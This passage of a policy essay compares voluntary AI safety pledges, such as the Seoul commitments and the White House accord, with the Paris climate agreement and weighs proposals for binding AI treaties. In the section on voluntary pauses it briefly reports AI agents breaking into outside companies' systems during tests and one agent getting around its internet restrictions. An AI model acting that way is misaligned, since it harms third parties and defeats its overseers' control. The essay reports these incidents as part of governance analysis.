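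Nuclear weapons also offered a large prize, yet governments cooperated on them to some extent. The post argues that AGI is different because a country could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, whereas the loser of a race to AGI might be unable to respond. This assumes that the winner stays ahead. As the post acknowledges, rivals might steal the winning system or build on similar published systems. Either would make the prize smaller and restraint more attractive.

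*Notes from the other existential risk* cites China as a reason for hope. Many climate campaigners once saw the country as a wrecker, but it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels, and the essay suggests that people may be misjudging it on AI as well. The comparison is weak in one respect, because China helped the climate by making a product it could sell, whereas restraint on AI may mean giving one up. The essay also concedes that AI's large benefits make restraint much harder to argue for than it was with fossil fuels.

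The sceptics have the better argument about a race to build the most powerful systems, but AI safety also includes easier problems. AI Impacts, writing about a future in which governments lead AI development, classes the technical work of making AI safe as a "single best effort", meaning that one country could solve a problem and give the answer to everyone. Common testing standards might be largely a matter of coordination. Voluntary pledges could be enough for much of this work, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that researchers in rival countries already cooperate on AI. Some people regard even this cooperation as a security risk. The worry is hard to dismiss because, as Blomquist and colleagues explain, some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government that shares it may help a rival catch up.

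## What voluntary pledges on AI exist, and have they been kept?

Governments and AI companies have made many voluntary promises about AI, and outside groups have tracked some of them closely. This record is shorter than the one for climate pledges, but it shows how pledges work when applied to AI.

Some of these promises cover about as many countries as the Paris Agreement. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has 193 signatory countries, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). It is not legally binding, and it addresses governments rather than companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has written a treaty on AI that would be binding. Eighteen countries and the European Union had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it.

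The arrangements below deal more directly with advanced AI.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they promised, and to whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To one another: cooperation on the risks of frontier AI | Nobody |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | To the British and South Korean governments and the public: a published safety framework with limits on risk | Independent trackers |
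| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | Developers that volunteer | To the public: answers to a questionnaire on safety | Anyone who reads the answers |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or UK | To one another: inclusive and sustainable AI | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members | No pledges: scientists report and governments talk | – |
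| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 governments and organisations, including the US | To one another: wider access to trustworthy AI | Nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | To the President: internal controls and outside audits | Auditors and company boards |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Two governments | To each other: talks on risks and a channel for incidents | Nobody |

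### What the summits and accords have produced

At Bletchley Park, several companies also agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three of the four developers concerned had reportedly not done so by April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The later summits in Paris and New Delhi involved more governments but focused less on catastrophic risks, similar to the broad and shallow treaties in Barrett's theory.

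The G7 questionnaire covers seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes every answer in full. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted substantive answers, but that Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, had not.

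The UN's two new bodies don't ask anyone for a pledge. The scientific panel is meant to tell governments what researchers know about AI, roughly as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. This could eventually reduce disagreement about how dangerous AI is, which is one of the things that make it a difficult subject for pledges.

President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* lists the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the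 Vice President presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

The American government could check little of this itself. Its centre for testing AI has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)). The public will therefore depend on what the companies and their auditors disclose. The accord is too new for anyone to know whether the companies are keeping it.

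The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in May 2026, after about two years. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). News coverage of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November doesn't make clear whether that exchange took place.

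After that meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev also skipped formal negotiations, but each publicly announced which weapons he would withdraw. The Shenzhen understanding doesn't define a "major" military action or which decisions people must make, so neither side could easily show that the other had broken it.

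### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are the best test of AI pledges because they include a deadline and several specific promises. Each company agreed to publish a framework covering how it would measure the severe risks of its frontier models, the threshold at which a risk would become "intolerable", and how it would stay below that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies promised to publish details of their thresholds before the Paris AI summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

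Each company chooses its own thresholds, just as each country writes its own climate pledge. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed at first, and four joined later. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said formal regulation would have to follow.

Several groups have since checked what the companies did.

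| Tracker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Whether the 16 original signatories had publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge | 6 had; 10 had not |
| METR, December 2025 | Whether the 20 signatories had published a framework | 12 had, 6 had not, 2 had published something narrower |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | How well 12 published frameworks met 65 weighted criteria | Many elements missing or vague |
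| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | The safety practices of nine leading companies, seven of them signatories | 5 of the 7 had published a framework |

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published its grades nine days after the deadline. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic. Even the companies that had published on time had vague thresholds that left out some risks.

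METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published frameworks, listed 11 in an earlier copy and had added only Nvidia's by December 2025. METR counts documents without judging them, and by its count 60 per cent of signatories had delivered a framework. The share was 38 per cent in The Midas Project's stricter test and 71 per cent among the signatories that the Future of Life Institute looked at. The differences come mostly from which companies each group included and whether it accepted a published document as enough.

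Publishing a framework is also the easy part of the pledge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a French research organisation. They used standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to assess how each company identifies, analyses and deals with risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. They conclude that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

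Suppose a framework promises strong safeguards once a model gives "significant help" to someone making a biological weapon. If a model doubles an amateur's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent, the company could say that this help is not significant, and a critic could say that it is. If the framework had set the limit at 1.5 per cent, they could argue only about the measurement. Numerical thresholds are rare, according to the Future of Life Institute. China's promise to reach peak emissions "around" 2030 is also vague, but emissions are at least measured in an agreed unit.

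### How the report card works

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade companies from A to F in six areas, then averaged their grades. The experts used public documents and a company survey to assess 37 indicators, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each one. These are the results for safety frameworks, with those from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for comparison.

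| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | – | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | D- |
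| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |

Signing the pledge was a weak predictor of what a company did. Mistral signed and got an F, while Alibaba Cloud didn't sign and scored slightly higher, partly because it has a dedicated safety team. But all five companies with a framework had signed, so the pledge may have encouraged them to write one. Several would probably have published a framework anyway. Anthropic published its own in 2023, before the Seoul pledge existed.

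Overall scores, which also cover matters such as whistleblowing and harm to users, fell for seven of the eight companies graded in both editions. Their average dropped from 1.56 to 1.39, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Some of the drop may reflect the newer edition's added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Letter grades can also make small changes look large. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28.

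The graders are not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, since the customers then choose the safeguards. The complaint is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

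### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most companies by promising, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed this promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

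Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. If its competitors carried on, the least careful of them would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals.

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel wanted the pause to remain a red line whatever competitors did, because companies can all end up with lower standards if each uses the others as an excuse. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments. OpenAI's framework, for example, now allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor is less careful.

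Suppose there are nine developers, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop if all the others do. If every promise depends on all the others, they stop only when all nine are willing, which has a probability of about 39 per cent (0.9⁹). If the promises were unconditional and equally reliable, about eight of the nine would stop on average. Anthropic would reply that eight may not be enough. If this is a weakest-link problem, the ninth could still cause the disaster, and it would have gained on its rivals in the meantime.

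A conditional promise can be strong. Schmidt and Ockenfels's common minimum made people more generous because its condition applied to everyone. Anthropic's new condition frees the company from pausing if others continue, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to pause if Anthropic does.

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development together, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of these proposals would require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time, on terms that others could verify. None offered to go first, and the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

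The critics seem right that a promise that lapses under competition is likely to lapse just when people need it. But Anthropic's description of its own incentives is hard to fault, and it is close to what Barrett would have predicted. The panel concludes that safety can no longer depend on companies governing themselves. It also raised Anthropic's framework grade from C+ to B- in the edition that followed the retreat, apparently because the new policy is more detailed, even though that policy drops the company's most demanding promise.

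### Pauses that no law required

Companies slowed down several times in 2026, even though their pledges had become weaker. In the spring, Anthropic held back Mythos from public release. The model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, so only the first delay was voluntary.

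In August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. This is probably the best evidence that a threshold of the kind promised in Seoul can change what a company does. OpenAI still began releasing Astra in September, with its most dangerous cyber capabilities restricted.

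Other pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then stopped one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause most other work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month, Reuters cited a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

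These decisions show that companies will sometimes slow down in a very competitive market even when no law makes them. But they don't show that pledges work, because a company whose software has just attacked another business has good reasons of its own to stop, including lawsuits, worried customers and the security of its systems. Stopping brings private benefits of the kind in Hale's model, and these may be enough to make the company fix a problem that has already embarrassed it. They give it less reason to act on a danger that hasn't yet appeared, especially one that would mostly harm other people.

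Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. That may be acceptable when a mistake leads to a break-in that engineers can contain, but it would offer little protection if the first serious accident were irreversible.

### Which promises became law?

Governments have turned some of these promises into legal duties, mostly the ones about disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes part of the Seoul pledge compulsory. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone or a model that deceives its developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe.

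| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The European code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they meet the binding requirements of the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act, whereas a company that doesn't sign the Seoul commitments has no obligations under them.

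Legal duties can fill gaps that companies leave open. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, but California law requires it to do so. Laws also cover companies that are reluctant to act voluntarily. This matters because the summer 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* found a widening gap between reluctant and willing companies. With "no common regulatory floor", a few companies were adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic precautions.

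It is hard to know whether the pledges helped bring about these laws. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds on the frameworks, so companies had at least worked out a format that lawmakers could use. Several companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws also influenced the frameworks.

The White House accord could gain some legal weight without a new statute. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If most leading developers hire outside auditors, for instance, a company that doesn't may find it harder to persuade a court that it was careful. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits by law.

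The promise to stop has been much harder to write into law. The incident rules in California and New York require developers to tell the authorities what went wrong, but not to halt at a particular level of risk. Companies have accepted reporting more readily than stopping, much as governments did in Paris.

### How the record compares with Paris

AI companies met their deadline more often than governments did. Ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories had not fully kept their promises by the deadline, while 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline for their 2035 climate pledges. But governments caught up later. About 79 per cent had filed their pledges within eighteen months, while 60 per cent of the Seoul signatories had published a safety framework after ten months, and progress among the companies had almost stopped. A company's safety framework is also a much simpler document than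 a climate plan for a whole economy.

Participation is much narrower than in the Paris Agreement. Only 20 companies signed in Seoul, but they include most of the leading developers. Because there are so few leading developers, the absence of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud matters more than the absence of two average countries from a climate treaty would.

Climate and AI pledges differ most clearly in whether they have grown stronger or weaker. Even the weak recent climate pledges mostly followed the ratchet in form, but the Seoul commitments have no equivalent rule. Within two years, four of the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause, while their models were becoming much more capable. A country must also give a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy at any time.

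Nobody can calculate an equivalent of the emissions gap for AI, because there is no agreed unit of danger and no agreed limit. Without these, twelve safety frameworks can't be added up and compared with a limit. The averaged opinions of seven experts are about as close as anyone has come, but they can't show how far the world is from being safe.

Unlike the Paris Agreement's official reviewers, the outside groups that track AI pledges say bluntly whether a pledge is adequate and name the companies that fall short. That is one advantage, but these groups have no right to inspect anything. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, and the reviewers relied largely on what the other five chose to disclose.

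## What would a Paris-style agreement on AI contain, and what could it not do?

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, outgoing UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to go further than these scattered promises and develop within a year a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The Paris Agreement shows how to get nearly every country to accept a set of principles, but it is a much poorer guide to building such oversight.

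### What the proposals borrow from Paris

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, proposes combining features of the Paris Agreement and nuclear non-proliferation in *What AI Governance Demands* (2026; also published by Pearls and Irritations as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*). She takes voluntary commitments, regular updates, mutual pressure and broad participation from the climate treaty, and testing, limits and verification from arms control. Companies would have to report incidents and protect their models from theft, and independent testers would examine any system that could threaten, for example, cybersecurity or biological safety. Political bodies could impose consequences on anyone who ignored their commitments. The Paris Agreement has no such bodies, which is part of why it was easy to join. Palacio doesn't explain why governments that refused penalties over climate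 would accept them over AI.

*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a conference paper from Singapore, argues that imposing goals on states doesn't get more of them to join, but that letting them choose their goals freely doesn't produce results. It proposes combining voluntary commitments with peer accountability and shared goals, along with separate rules for different uses of AI, phased introduction and technical help for developing countries. Separate rules make sense because governments can agree on testing standards more easily than on limits on an AI race. Peer accountability is more doubtful, given how little review has changed climate pledges.

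*Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, an essay in Harvard International Review, is more sceptical. It credits Paris with wide participation, but notes that governments may avoid criticising others' failures for fear of exposing their own. The United States and China may also be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate. It adds that most experts who compare the two fields would rather copy the UN's climate science panel than its treaties. The UN has since set up such a panel for AI, so a Paris-style agreement would now have to offer more than shared information.

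### A shared goal, and something to measure

There is no agreed unit for measuring the danger of AI, as there is for emissions (tonnes) or warming (degrees). The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and outsiders have some chance of counting the specialised chips those runs need.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent proposals and found that most would regulate models above some amount of training compute. The proposals share no threshold comparable to the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal. The proposed amounts range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

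Compute also differs from carbon dioxide, which warms the planet according to the total emitted, no matter who emits it. A hundred training runs of 10²² operations each use as much compute as one run of 10²⁴, but they produce a hundred weak models instead of one strong one. A limit on the world's total compute would therefore miss most of the danger, which depends on the largest runs.

The link between compute and capability keeps changing too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds every year, as developers find better methods. This is as if each tonne of carbon dioxide caused three times as much warming as it would have the year before. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of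 243 over five years, the length of a Paris cycle, and a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would then be as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today.

Negotiators could instead set a target for the risk itself. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. But nobody can yet analyse how an AI system that hasn't been built might fail, as engineers can for a reactor.

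So governments would probably settle for a goal without a number, such as keeping AI under human control. Participants in Barbados urged support for an initiative with this aim, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Similarly, the 1992 climate convention called for stabilising greenhouse gases but named no level. A goal like this can hold a large group of countries together, and rivals can endorse it while racing each other to develop AI. But nobody could use it to work out whether their pledges were enough.

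### Reporting and expert review

Each country could keep a register of its large training runs, AI chips and serious incidents, in place of an emissions inventory. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could report how much each customer uses and verify customers' identities, as banks do. Guterres also wants countries to share information about near misses.

Of four ways to check such reports, Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible, followed by remote sensing such as satellite images, then inspections, then devices built into the chips. The easier methods show where chips are, but finding out what the chips are doing takes inspectors or special hardware. A government might therefore know that a rival has a huge data centre without knowing whether anyone there is training a forbidden model. In a race, the projects that rivals most want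 to see would also be the most likely to be missing from the register. Critics of the Council of Europe's AI treaty already complain about its exceptions for private and military activities.

Expert reviewers would have to test the models, and the science of testing is immature. The UK's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Changing the wording of a question can change the result, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A government that feared falling behind could dismiss a worrying result on those grounds.

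The most rigorous tests also require access to a model's inner workings. Few governments would let foreigners examine their most valuable systems this closely, so each country's institute would probably test its own companies' models and ask the others to trust the findings. British and American institutes have tested models together, but it is much harder to imagine Washington trusting a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model is safe, or Beijing trusting an American institute's finding about an American one. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an international agency, which might reduce the suspicion, but Chatham House doubts that existing international institutions have the technical capacity or the power to constrain leading states and companies.

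### Stocktakes, help for poorer countries and exit

A stocktake of AI would have little to add up, but it could describe the most capable systems, their safeguards and the worst incidents. It would have to happen far more often than every five years. Two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. The Paris rule against singling out individual states would make little sense for AI, because any finding about the most capable systems would be about the United States and China.

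Help for poorer countries is the part of the Paris model that transfers most easily to AI, because it can be measured in hours of computing time. Participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share. Scholefield and colleagues consider this kind of benefit sharing one of the two most promising incentives for joining an agreement, along with trade. Spreading chips around the world makes them harder to monitor, but a shared regional data centre is easier to inspect than the same chips in fifty separate buildings. An AI race could increase this help, since the leading countries want customers abroad, though they might attach conditions that serve their own companies.

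*What AI governance can learn from climate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Paris failed partly because there was no penalty for leaving. It suggests penalizing departure through market access or legal liability. Such penalties would help only if membership required something, because otherwise a government could stay in the agreement and file a weak pledge.

### A sample pledge

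Suppose a country with a leading AI developer files the following pledge.

1. From 2028, companies in our territory will notify our AI safety institute before any training run above 10²⁵ operations.
2. The institute will test each of these models before release for help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the ability to escape human control.
3. If the institute finds the risk unacceptable, we will halt training.
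4. We will tell the other parties about serious incidents and near misses within 72 hours.
5. We will provide ten million chip-hours a year to a regional pool for poorer countries.

This is more precise than most real pledges on AI, but a government could keep to its wording and do very little.

| Promise | What other countries could check | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Chip purchases, power use and cloud records | Companies train just below the threshold |
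| Testing | Published results | The institute chooses easy tests |
| Halting | Very little without inspectors | The institute never finds a risk unacceptable |
| Incidents | Only incidents that become public | Officials call few events serious |
| Chip-hours | Hours delivered | The country donates old, slow chips |

A fixed threshold would also weaken over time. If training methods keep improving threefold each year, a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations in three years' time will match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, and the company won't have to notify anyone. To stay equally strict, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years and 4 × 10²² after five. Renewing the same compute threshold would therefore loosen the commitment, which isn't true of renewing the same climate target. The pledge should include the yearly reduction from the start, even though this would bring a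 growing number of small developers under the rules.

Countries racing to build AI would find some of these promises harder to keep than others. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If testing delays each release by two months while work on the next model continues, the leading country's released models would still be about five months ahead. Notification and incident reports would reduce the lead even less. But halting training for seven months would erase it, and the institute would be most likely to recommend a halt when a new model seemed most powerful. A country that is already behind has no lead to absorb a delay, so it may resent even the two months.

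The country could promise to halt only if its rivals do, as Anthropic now does in effect, but then nobody has to go first. It would be better for the leading countries to negotiate one threshold and one set of tests for all of them. In the Munich experiments, a common minimum produced more cooperation than individual commitments, even when nobody enforced it. But a shared threshold and tests would give up the central feature of Paris, that each country writes its own pledge.

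### Two binding alternatives

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" in which safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Public testers with access to a model's inner workings would examine every model above the threshold during its development. Accredited auditors would check the developer's security and its handling of risk. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to pause development; otherwise it could continue. The treaty would ideally cover military systems, and it would need both the United States and China.

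Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose a much stricter agreement. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and be monitored, while smaller runs would need no permission.

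To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, sixteen would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

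Better training methods would soon undermine these limits. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model fell by two thirds each year, the 16-chip allowance would have to fall below one chip within three years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on more capable general AI, while still allowing specific applications such as self-driving cars.

| | Paris-style pledges | Conditional treaty | Compute cap |
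|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Each country | AI safety institutes | The coalition, led by the US and China |
| What happens above it | Whatever the country promised | Training continues unless testers find an unacceptable risk | No training |
| Who checks | Reviewers who read reports | Public testers, private auditors and inspectors | Inspectors at data centres, plus intelligence agencies |
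| What happens if a country refuses | Criticism | No fixed penalty | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

The last row shows a weak point in the conditional treaty. Each government would have to make its own companies pause, and the proposal sets no penalty for a government that refuses. Like the sample pledge, the treaty would depend on the goodwill of the country with the most to lose from a pause.

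### When should a limit end?

A government may refuse to join if it can't see how the restrictions would ever end. Finke examines this problem for an agreement among NATO members and China to cap training compute. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

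Each obvious condition for relaxing the cap has a flaw. If the cap expires on a fixed date, companies will prepare by stockpiling chips. If it ends after a period without AI incidents, someone who wants to keep the cap could cause an incident. A panel of experts could decide when AI was safe enough, but governments might not accept its judgement on something this important. Finke recommends a five-year first phase, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the phase by two years or end the agreement.

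This arrangement favours the country that least wants the cap, because that country can block the conditions, refuse the extension and be free of the limit after five years. Extending the cap automatically unless members vote to end it would remove this advantage, but fewer governments might then join.

Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months. If members had to give a year's notice, the outsider could train freely for eight months before they could respond. With four months' notice, members could resume training at about the time the outsider began.

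| Treaty | Notice required | Has anyone left? |
|---|---|---|
| New START (nuclear weapons) | 3 months | No, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | No |
| **Finke's proposed cap on AI** | **4 months** | – |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan |

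Four months is short, but about 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites have shorter notice periods. His reasoning covers only threats from outside the agreement, though, and he would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. The member most likely to leave may be one of the two leaders. It could prepare in secret, as the Soviet Union did during the test moratorium, and the short notice would give the others little time to react.

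### The case against binding limits

The most immediate objection is that governments won't agree to them. President Trump said in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet, but they expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

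The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing could be that start. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue has no verification and isn't arms control. It recommends judging the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Such steps can lead to treaties, but they can also be as far as two rivals are willing to go.

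An agreement would also be hard to verify. Many AI chips are already in use around the world, and voluntary registration wouldn't reassure anyone, since each side would suspect the other of hiding some. Policing restrictions on research is even harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the restricted research, and propose checking on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But one undetected breakthrough could matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

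The world would also lose some of the benefits of AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed cap. People could keep using existing models, but a new one of that size would be illegal. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They reply to the concern about surveillance that superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They may be right that this is worse, but the surveillance could still do harm.

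Whether a long halt is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a halt would sacrifice 2 per cent of everything the world values and halve the risk of losing all of it. It would be worthwhile if that risk is above 4 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The rest gave lower figures, and people on either side of the 4 per cent threshold can find experts who agree with them.

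This disagreement matters less for the conditional treaty because that treaty stops only the models that testers consider too dangerous. But it depends much more on the tests, which are not yet reliable.

### A framework convention with later protocols

Besides a Paris-style agreement or a worldwide ban, negotiators could begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues summarise, favour this for AI because governments could commit firmly where they agree and loosely where they don't. Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols in advance, with a timetable for negotiating them, so that the convention doesn't remain vague.

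This approach has a mixed record. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the successful Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol, which tried to cap emissions but failed because the United States refused to ratify it, according to Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change*. Montreal probably did better because it was much cheaper to comply with.

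A closer precedent is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments agreed on a protocol against lasers designed to blind people. Scher and colleagues cite it as evidence that states can stop a dangerous technology early. It was probably easier to agree on because few armies thought such lasers important. Armies do want weapons that choose their own targets, so limiting those is harder. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials urged governments to use the convention's November conference to open talks on a binding agreement about these weapons (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

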